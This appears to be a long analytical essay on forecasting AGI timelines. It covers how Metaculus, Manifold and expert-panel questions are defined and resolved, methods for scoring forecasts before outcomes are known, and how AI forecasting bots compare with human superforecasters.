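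The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 final, in which four judges each questioned a chatbot and a person for 25 minutes in each of four rounds. A chatbot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The contest ran without judges in 2019 and then ended, so the question, which Metaculus opened in January 2020, has always depended on somebody else staging a similar test. Metaculus administrators have said that the judges must be reasonably well informed and try to expose the machine.

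Even a perfect imitation of a person could fail the test. If judges can only guess, each has a 50% chance of being fooled, and the chance that at least two out of four are fooled is 11/16, or 69%, which is hardly passing "reliably". Knowing too much can also reveal a chatbot, since few people can state the exact population of Norway.

At the console's 60 frames a second, 100 hours of Montezuma's Revenge is 21.6 million frames. *TopoExplore* (2026) tested two specialised exploration programs, which reached the last of the 24 rooms in about 60% of runs. The successful runs took a median of 42 to 43 million frames, about twice the 100-hour allowance. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that an agent can finish the level after visiting only 15 rooms, so completing it would not show that the agent had visited all 24.

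On the stronger list, the robotic condition, assembling a detailed model car, looks hardest. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot, among other bodies, but assembling the car is a finer job. However, one demonstration is enough for this condition, and one well-designed test is enough for the Turing condition, whereas the weak question requires a system to pass "reliably".

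Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the stronger question's rules, which allow three routes to an answer. A system can demonstrate that it meets every criterion, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it does, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. Metaculus administrators judge whether a Turing test was well designed. A developer's statement could therefore settle the question without any system building a model car. Brockman's remark doesn't qualify because he was talking about AGI in general, not these conditions.

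The list has also changed. Manifold's copy requires a 90% average on MMLU and at least 75% on every subject, but the version that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* saved in March 2026 requires only the average. Metaculus seems to have dropped the minimum after many people had already forecast. The change was probably sensible, since faulty answer keys in a single subject could have prevented a positive resolution, but it made the event easier to reach.

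### How the dates moved

The table gives the crowd's median dates, with the middle half of its distribution in brackets where available.

| Time of forecast | Weak question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2024 | October 2026 (September 2025 – May 2029) | April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) |
| Late December 2025 | | May 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
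| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |

(The February figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* and the latest ones from Metaculus itself.)

The weak question's median moved almost 11 months later between the first and last rows, although AI won Olympiad gold in between. By the summer of 2026, the question was still open and more than 40% of the earlier distribution lay in the past. Removing that part and rescaling the rest, to account only for the passage of time, would put the median at about the start of 2029. The actual median was September 2027, more than a year earlier, so the forecasters did respond to progress.

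The stronger question's median moved three years later during 2025, then two and a half years earlier in 2026. The way Metaculus combines forecasts makes such swings easier. For dates, it averages the forecasters' probability curves and publishes the date at which the average reaches 50%. In the formula it has published, the *n*th forecast, counting from the oldest, has a weight of

$$w_n \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

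With 1,800 forecasters, the 60 or so who predicted most recently have half the total weight. This keeps the forecast current, but it also lets a few dozen people move the median a long way.

In another Metaculus question, the median forecast is 28 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to September 2027, the median for weak AGI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the stronger question. Medians from separate questions don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the one about superintelligence. But anyone who read only the titles would conclude that AI will become superintelligent before it becomes general. Perhaps forecasters expect the model car and the two-hour Turing test to delay the resolution of the stronger question.

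Manifold's copy of the stronger question showed an expected year of 2036. Manifold reports the mean, which falls later than the median because the distribution has a long tail, so its 23 traders did not necessarily disagree with Metaculus.

### The expert panel's definition

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. It also asked what year this would happen, if it does. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

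The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. A footnote in the same post instead defines AGI as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", with no limit on cost. The post reports the results under the two-part definition, so panelists probably saw that one, and the footnote looks like a loose summary. The difference matters because the best person in a field is much harder to beat than someone at the 90th percentile.

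Metaculus's stronger question requires robotic skill, which the panel's definition leaves out, but the question is easier to satisfy in most other ways. A system could pass a Turing test, two written benchmarks and an assembly task and still be a poor accountant or lawyer, and it could cost any amount to run. Seven traders on a Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the Metaculus question will not be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI.

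The dates also need converting before comparison. The panel's year assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, while Metaculus's date doesn't assume arrival by any deadline. With an 80% chance of arrival by 2100, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the overall median at about 2057, though this is approximate because it combines medians of separate answers. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20%, while Metaculus gives its own list a 75% chance by October 2036.

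The gap between November 2030 and 2057 therefore reflects different definitions as well as different people, so it is not a 27-year disagreement about the speed of AI. Nobody has asked the same people both questions.

Settling a question by majority also requires the panel to keep running for decades, and it gives panelists a reason to predict each other's opinions. A related problem affected an earlier question, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of several scenarios of progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the Institute reported the answers as probabilities. A panelist who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario would answer 30% but see no chance of a majority. The same answer could come from a panelist who sees a 30% chance that everybody will choose it and a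 70% chance that nobody will, which means a 30% chance of a majority. The Institute changed the wording of its report after the criticism, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this confusion by asking directly for the probability of a majority.

### From capability to a settled question

A question settles as "yes" only if AI can do the task and a series of people then do their part:

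$$P(\text{yes}) = P(\text{capable}) \times P(\text{tested}) \times P(\text{reported}) \times P(\text{accepted})$$

Suppose forecasters are 90% sure of the capability, 70% sure that someone will test it, and 90% sure of each of the last two steps. Each probability is conditional on the previous steps having happened by the deadline, so their forecast should be the product of the four, or 51%. A reader who takes this as doubt about the technology will badly misjudge forecasters who are 90% sure of the capability.

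Several conditions multiply in the same way. If each of four independent conditions has a 90% chance of being demonstrated by some date, the chance for all four is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

If the four conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 84% for all four together to reach 50%, so the median date for the list would be later than the median date for any single condition. Conditions that depend on the same underlying progress are not independent, though. If each had a 90% chance and all four always arrived together, the joint probability would also be 90%. But a new chatbot gives people little reason to stage a Turing test or buy a model car, so the testing steps may be closer to independent than the capabilities are.

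Requiring a single system lowers the chance further. An internal OpenAI model stronger than GPT-6 Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The AGI Society points out that when abilities are spread over several systems, no single system necessarily has them all.

The formula leaves out false positives. Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* would have resolved "yes" if Sam Altman, Greg Brockman or another top executive had made the claim, whether or not it was true. Brockman's remark came about eight months after the deadline. The price of a market like this estimates the probability that a company will announce AGI, not that AGI exists.

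### Five ways criteria fail

The simplest way for a question to fail is to include a condition that nobody tests. The model car is a good example because companies have little to gain from building one. Traders asked the creator of Manifold's weak AGI market what would happen if nobody ran the Loebner test. He replied that he would settle the market as "yes" if he and most industry experts thought the system qualified, which replaces the missing test with a question about opinion.

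Tests are also sometimes discontinued, as the Loebner Prize was, or stop being informative when models get too good for them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, measured on new and harder tasks. Anyone who had written a question about the older tasks would have to decide whether results on the new ones count.

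Sometimes a company removes a rating that a forecasting question depends on. In AI Digest's survey, the median volunteer gave a 40% chance that OpenAI's persuasion rating would rise from medium to high, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. Voiding such questions would bias the forecasting record if companies tended to drop categories just before a model reached the higher level, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did so here.

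Other questions depend on companies to report results. OpenAI published no score for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, a benchmark of paid work, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). A question about that score would have stayed open or been resolved using an older model's score. Companies can also choose which result to emphasise. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the standard setup as letting the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score. A question about whether any model would pass 90% could resolve either way unless it specified the setup.

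Finally, judges have discretion. The creator of the weak AGI market told traders that he expected the milestone to arrive but was betting "no" because he doubted that industry experts would recognise it, so he was going to rule on his own bet. Discretion causes problems even when the judge has nothing at stake. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster graded her own prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She first decided that AI had proved her wrong, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

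Each failure affects the three methods differently.

| Failure | Prediction market | Forecasting tournament | Expert survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs the test | Traders' money stays tied up, or "no" wins at the deadline | Forecasters go unscored, or score well for predicting inaction | Answers about feasibility are unaffected, but nobody can check them |
| The test retires | Traders bet on the ruling | Administrators choose a substitute or void the question | Organisers can keep the wording, though respondents may not know the test |
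| The owner deletes the category | A refund or a loss, depending on the rules | The question is void | Little harm unless someone wants to score it |
| Companies control reporting | Insiders can profit from unpublished results | Forecasters must guess what companies will publish | Little effect on questions about what is feasible |
| Judges have discretion | Disputes cost money, and a judge may hold a position | Scores depend on the administrators | Each respondent applies a private definition |

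Surveys avoid most of these problems because nobody has to resolve their questions. This makes them the most direct way to ask about capability, but it also gives respondents little reason to read the definition closely, and small changes in framing can move their predicted dates by decades. Market traders have the strongest reason to study the rules, so prices tend to reflect them, including loopholes that a reader interested in the technology would want to ignore. Tournament forecasters also have a reason to read the rules if the question will be scored soon, but much less if it may stay open until the 2030s. Nobody knows how many of Metaculus's 1,900 forecasters on the stronger question have read all its conditions.

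### Writing a better question

A good question specifies the version of the test, the setup, who may run it, and what happens if the test disappears or nobody runs it. The answer to the stronger Metaculus question is the date on which the winning system's capabilities became public, even if the committee rules on them later, so a slow ruling can delay the settlement without changing the answer.

Lists of conditions work better when they allow a miss, because one neglected item then can't hold up the whole list. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposed ten varied tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If each task independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance of all ten is 35%, and the chance of at least eight is 93%. Under the same assumption, requiring three of four conditions instead of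 all four raises the chance from 66% to 95%.

The pass mark of a test should also allow for chance. Manifold's *AGI When?* refers to a Metaculus question by Matthew Barnett, whose Turing test lasts at least two hours and has expert judges and expert human participants. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the people. With five people, this means that at least half the judges must not rank the AI last. A perfect imitation would have a five-in-six chance of avoiding last place with each judge. With four independent judges, it would pass 98% of the time, compared with 69% under the Loebner rule.

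Precise wording can exclude events that most readers would count. In the spring of 2026 the expert panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because the models had already been released.

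Organisers can reduce that problem by asking forecasters separately when a system will be able to meet the conditions and when the question will settle as "yes" under its written criteria. The gap between the two dates would show how much delay forecasters expect from testing, reporting and rulings. Only the settlement date would have a clear answer, so forecasts of capability would still need to be scored some other way.

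## Scoring forecasts before the answer is known

Even a carefully worded question about 2046 can't be resolved before 2046. Until then, organisers can't use accuracy on it to pay forecasters, rank them or give the best ones more weight, and traders who bet on it have their money tied up. Researchers have proposed rewarding people for predicting each other's forecasts, which are available immediately, or replacing the distant question with ones that resolve sooner. Either approach is useful only if people can forecast decades ahead at all, and there is little evidence on whether they can.

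### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past forecasting exercises in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and concluded that we can learn little from them about the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade, such as a 1964 forecast that the year 2000 would have "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Others are precise, but the data needed to check them are missing or contradictory. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and few exercises included a simple baseline for comparison. Often nobody planned to check the answers, so participants had little reason to try hard. The Good Judgment Project avoided most of these faults, but its questions resolved too soon to test long-range forecasting.

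According to Sempere, Philip Tetlock, who co-led that project, wrote in 2015 that nobody had shown they could forecast geopolitics or economics ten years out beyond the "excruciatingly obvious". Some of Tetlock's own older data later gave reason to soften that view. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The table gives Brier scores on the scale where a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

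| Horizon | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: experts | Borders: base rate | Borders: non-experts | Borders: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate columns show the error from giving every country the frequency that later turned out to be right, which nobody could have known in advance. Experts on nuclear proliferation had half that error, even at 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers in that time and 9% to the rest, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, expertise made no difference, and at 25 years both groups were only about 12% better than the base rate.

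These scores look excellent partly because the events were rare. Someone who forecast no new nuclear powers would have scored 0.12 at 25 years. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so the experts' success at spotting proliferation rests on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The study shows that useful 25-year forecasts are possible in some fields, but AI capabilities move fast, so it doesn't show that such forecasts are possible for AI.

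The researchers also compared ways of pooling the forecasts. An algorithm that tries to combine each person's distinct information did best at 5 and 10 years, but the plain mean did slightly better at 25. They suggest that forecasts at the longest range differ mostly because of noise, which averaging removes. With so few forecasters, this is only weak evidence for using simple pooling rules on distant questions.

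### Predicting a skilled group's median

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to reward forecasters on questions that nobody can settle. The organisers recruit people with good track records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median and pays a penalty for missing it:

$$\text{penalty} = (f - M)^2$$

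Here *f* is the person's forecast and *M* is the other group's median. If the median is 30%, a forecast of 30% receives no penalty and a forecast of 50% receives a penalty of 0.04.

A forecaster therefore scores best by submitting the median they expect from the other group. That median will match their own belief if they think the other group is unbiased and has found much the same evidence. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing their answer while everyone else keeps theirs.

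Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can also produce an equilibrium in which nobody does the work. Suppose three people must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They win if all three do serious modelling and say 500 million, but they also win if all three say zero without doing any. Saying zero stops working if everyone knows that at least one participant will always do the modelling, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same answer.

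Private knowledge is harder to handle. Karger, Monrad and colleagues consider a forecaster who has read an obscure article that each member of the other group has a 10% chance of finding. In a group of 50, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%, so the forecaster should use it. Confidential AI results are less likely to spread. If each member had a 1% chance of learning about an unreleased model, there would be a 61% chance that nobody in the group learned about it, so a forecaster who knew about the model would do better to ignore it.

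People may also care about the truth for its own sake. If someone believes *b*, expects the other group's median to be *m*, and gives truth and the prize weights of *α* and *π*, their best forecast is

$$f = \frac{\alpha b + \pi m}{\alpha + \pi}$$

A forecaster who believes the probability is 40%, expects the median forecast to be 20%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about reporting their own belief will say 25%. A bigger prize makes people work harder, but it also makes dissenters report forecasts further from what they believe.

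The experimental test had 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than a month ahead. The researchers told one group it would be scored against the outcomes and a second that it would be scored against a panel of superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. A third group had only a lottery. Judged by their best guesses, participants under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those scored against outcomes (p = 0.40 for the difference), and both groups beat the lottery group. When the researchers judged whole ranges instead, reciprocal scoring produced only about two thirds of the improvement that scoring against outcomes did.

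This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. It is weaker evidence for distant questions, partly because the horizon was so short. The participants were also predicting the forecasts of superforecasters who had a strong incentive to be accurate, because they were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes. On a twenty-year question, neither group would have that incentive.

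In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies very similarly (a correlation of 0.83 for 2020). Despite this agreement, they underestimated the number of deaths. In early August 2020, their pooled median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020 and 110,000 for 2021. About 379,000 people died in 2020, and another 317,000 died in 2021 by late September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

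The main danger in AI forecasting is an error that both groups share. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The organisers scored that question on the outcome, but if they had scored it against the superforecasters' median, the forecasts closest to 2.3% would have scored best, whether or not AI won the medal.

| Forecast | Penalty against the superforecasters' median | Brier score once AI won gold |
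|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0 | 0.95 |
| 8.6% (the experts' forecast) | 0.004 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Reciprocal scoring would have ranked these forecasts in reverse order of accuracy. A larger panel would have helped only if its members held different views.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends such scores as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. It also proposes using them for matters that have no outcome, such as how insightful an explanation is.

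### Answers that are more common than people expect

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does not reward people for agreeing with the majority. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Someone who gives answer *k* scores

$$\ln\frac{x_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{x_j}$$

In this formula *x* is the share of people who give a particular answer, *y* is the share this person predicted, and *ȳ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, and the second penalizes predicting the shares badly. If 30% of respondents say "yes" when everyone predicted 20%, the first term is ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, for a "yes" and ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13, for a "no".

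The method rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who believes "yes" should expect "yes" to be somewhat more common than people who believe "no" will predict. If others are honest, the group is large and everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, people can expect to score highest by giving their true opinion. Karger, Monrad and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the method made people more honest in online surveys, though more honest answers are not necessarily more accurate.

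The "surprisingly popular" rule uses the same two questions to pool the answers. It chooses whichever answer is more common than people predicted, even if most people reject it. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers know of a result that makes a milestone likely by 2040. They say "yes" and, aware that few others know of the result, predict that 30% will say "yes". The other 70 say "no" and predict that 10% will say "yes". The average prediction is 16%, but 30% actually say "yes", so the rule picks "yes", while a majority vote would pick "no". When Prelec and colleagues tested the rule in 2017 on questions with known answers, such as state capitals and art prices, it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

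The numbers would be the same if the 30 researchers had believed a false rumour. The rule finds opinions that spread among people who know they are in a minority, and such people often, but not always, know something that others don't. The rule also can't help when nobody has the relevant knowledge. If 10% say "yes" and everyone predicts that 10% will, neither answer is surprisingly popular.

Methods like these also penalise people who misjudge their peers. Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI in the 2022 tournament overestimated how worried others were. Those participants would do badly at predicting a median or a distribution of answers, even if they were right about AI.

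### Markets that settle on a later forecast

A self-resolving market replaces the missing outcome with the final participant's forecast. In the design of Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, people arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. A person who moves the forecast from *p* to *q* then receives

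$$r\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

where *r* is the final forecast. This is the LMSR with a probability in place of the outcome. Someone who moves the forecast from 30% to 40% gains 0.067 if the last person says 50% and loses 0.066 if the last person says 20%. The last few participants receive a flat fee instead, because they are too close to the end to be scored fairly.

People might exaggerate to influence whoever forecasts last. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if enough people with new information forecast in between, because their information outweighs any one person's exaggeration. If each person has a clue that points the right way 70% of the time, the paper's formula shows that 45 later clues are enough to guarantee that a person's best guess of the final forecast is within one percentage point of their own belief. If the clues are right only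 60% of the time, the guarantee requires 149.

The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same prior, reasons perfectly and has information whose errors are independent of everyone else's. Fifty forecasters who extrapolate the same graph of AI progress provide little more information than one. If the graph is misleading, the last forecast will contain the same mistake as the others, and everyone who made it will be paid. The design does discourage copying, since repeating the previous forecast earns nothing.

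There is little experimental evidence. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether published findings would replicate. The replications were taking too long, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but it does not test a self-resolving market because the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results. The review also warns that a conventional market settled on its own closing price would be a bubble, because a contract would be worth only what traders expected others to pay.

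A newer design, *Evidence Markets* (2026), settles bets using evidence that traders submit. It uses a formula to score the evidence for each answer and draws the winner at random, with better-supported answers more likely to win. In the simplest version of such a formula, scores of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no" would give "yes" a 73% chance. Traders can profit by withholding evidence against their own position, so the design is meant to limit how much any one person's choice of evidence can change the odds.

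### When a share of votes looks like a probability

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses a slower kind of resolution by panel, in which members will later judge what happened. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any software engineer. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel, in December 2030, would choose each scenario as the closest to reality.

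The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, but the Institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expected share of votes can differ from the probability of an outcome. In an election, for example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

To turn the vote share into a probability, a reader has to know how divided the panel would be. Let *a* be the share that would choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and *b* the share that would choose it otherwise. An expert who expects a share *V* then gives rapid progress a probability of

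$$p = \frac{V-b}{a-b}$$

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Probability implied by an expected share of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |
| 55% | 2% | 40% |

The Institute's original wording was correct only if the panel always votes unanimously. Even the probability that "rapid" wins the vote would overstate the chance of the scenario happening as written, because panelists can choose it as the closest match when only some of its events have happened. The Institute can still score the forecasts of vote share in 2030.

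### Nearer milestones and conditional questions

Another approach is to score forecasts against real outcomes that will be known sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the think tank RAND, recommends supporting tournaments on intermediate milestones. It also advises governments to decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

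A milestone says something about a distant outcome only through a conditional forecast. Write *E* for the early event and *L* for the late one:

$$P(L) = P(E)\,P(L \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(L \mid \text{not } E)$$

Suppose a group gives a 60% chance that AI will complete such projects by the end of 2027. It puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 70% if that happens and 30% if it doesn't, which makes 54% overall. Organisers can score the 60% in 2028, but they have to wait until AGI arrives or 2035 ends to score the 70%, and they can never score the 30% if AI completes the projects by the end of 2027. If the 70% should have been 40%, the overall forecast should have been 36%, and scoring the 2027 forecast would not have revealed the mistake.

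The early event also has to affect the forecast of the later one. If the group gave AGI a 54% chance whether or not the milestone occurred, the milestone would be useless for this purpose. Leading benchmarks are poorly suited to a long chain of questions because, as the RAND report notes, scores on them tend to reach their ceiling within two years of release.

RAND also wants conditional questions about decisions, such as how timelines would change under different levels of investment. Readers can easily mistake the resulting forecasts for estimates of cause and effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues illustrate this with forecasts of deaths with and without a government mask mandate. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives may still expect more deaths with a mandate, because governments impose mandates when deaths are high. Similarly, people might expect more AI accidents in worlds with strict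 AI laws, because accidents lead to laws. The researchers propose asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and nothing else changed. Nobody can observe that outcome for a policy that was not adopted, so scoring these forecasts again requires something like reciprocal scoring.

Warnings cause a similar problem. Sempere points out that a forecast of high risk may lead people to reduce the risk, which makes the forecast look wrong. Asking forecasters to estimate the risk if nobody acts avoids this, but that question can't be resolved once somebody acts.

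### Whether short-range skill lasts

Organisers might also use scores on nearer questions to choose whom to trust about distant ones. This assumes that people who forecast well two years ahead also forecast well at twenty. Tetlock and colleagues offer some support, finding that experts on proliferation were slightly more accurate than non-experts at 5 years and had a larger lead at 25. On borders, where experts had no early lead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast. But these results compare groups on only two topics, and don't show that a person's score at 5 years predicts their score at 25.

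Organisers could check forecasts without any outcomes by testing whether they are consistent across time horizons. If the yearly risk of an event is constant, someone who gives it a 10% chance within five years should give it about 19% within ten years and 41% within 25. Most people in the study raised their forecasts too little for the longer horizons. The check works poorly for AI because a forecaster may have good reason to expect the yearly chance of a milestone to rise or fall.

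Even if forecasting skill lasts, more accurate forecasters may make much the same forecasts about the distant future as everyone else. In 1997 proliferation experts gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and non-experts gave it 13%. No such war happened, so the experts scored better. But for the next hundred years the experts gave 40% and the non-experts 42%, so choosing the more accurate group barely changes the long-run forecast. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy likewise showed no link to long-run forecasts.

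The experts' ranking also depended on whether a single event occurred. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 2007 and 2022, the experts' average Brier score on the question would have been 0.40 and the non-experts' 0.37.

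## AI systems as forecasters of AI progress

Every method so far depends on people's time, which limits how many questions an organiser can ask. AI forecasting systems answer in minutes. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave an answer of 7% with 212 sources. A competing system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how she read the wording.

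Nobody can check those answers before 2040, but there is now good evidence on how AI systems compare with the best human forecasters on questions that settle within months.

### How a forecasting bot works

A forecasting bot is a program that runs a language model several times on one question. Cassi AI's bot generates sub-questions and search queries, then keeps the recent, relevant results. Several models make forecasts from this material, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

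Metaculus runs simpler bots, which search for news, give a model the same prompt of about 30 lines five times, and submit a pooled answer. The prompt asks for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". It also recommends putting extra weight on the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This weighting is sensible in a tournament where 67% of the yes/no questions settled as "no", but it could make forecasts of AI progress too low.

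Pooling five runs of the same model reduces random variation, but not mistakes the model makes every time. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) therefore recommends spreading three to seven runs across models from different developers. It also reports that prizewinning bots in autumn 2025 called a model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 times for the other bots.

Many bot makers then recalibrate the result by Platt scaling, which multiplies the forecast's log odds by *b* and adds *a*, as in the equation that Le fitted to market prices. They choose *a* and *b* to fit questions that have already settled. Unlike plain extremizing, Platt scaling can also lower every forecast, if *a* is negative. For example, setting *a* to −0.4 and *b* to 1 turns 20% into 14%. Metaculus found that Platt scaling lowered bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by an average of 0.016.

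A bot can answer 300 questions in a season, so it soon has enough resolved questions to fit a correction to its forecasts. But most of those questions are not about AI, so the correction may not work for AI forecasts. An extremizing exponent tuned on geopolitical questions has the same risk.

### Beating the price on the page

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark with 500 questions in each round. A program generates half of them from data series such as share prices and conflict records. The other half come from prediction markets and polls, including Polymarket and Metaculus. In July 2026 the institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters' median. Cassi AI's system had an overall score statistically indistinguishable from theirs (p = 0.41) and ranked above them on the market questions.

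Superforecasters and AI systems answered different sets of questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that 39 superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have settled. AI systems have answered up to 3,076. To compare them, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's score on the same questions. This assumes that beating the market by a given margin was as hard in 2024 as it is now. Good Judgment objects to the old human baseline, and the Institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

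Good Judgment's other objection is that forecasters see a market price along with each question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by repeating the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
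| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. These questions therefore mostly measure how much a forecaster adds to a market. Many distant AI questions have no well-informed price to start from, and without one the baseline models barely beat a coin toss. (Those models also had no access to news, so the best systems would probably lose less.)

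### Ten good bots or 274

Metaculus's tournaments have a current human baseline, because professional forecasters take part each season. In spring 2026 ten of them had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss their forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing the professionals' answers. Metaculus took the median of each team's probabilities on yes/no questions and scored the bots by

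$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}$$

using the probabilities of whichever answer turned out to be right.

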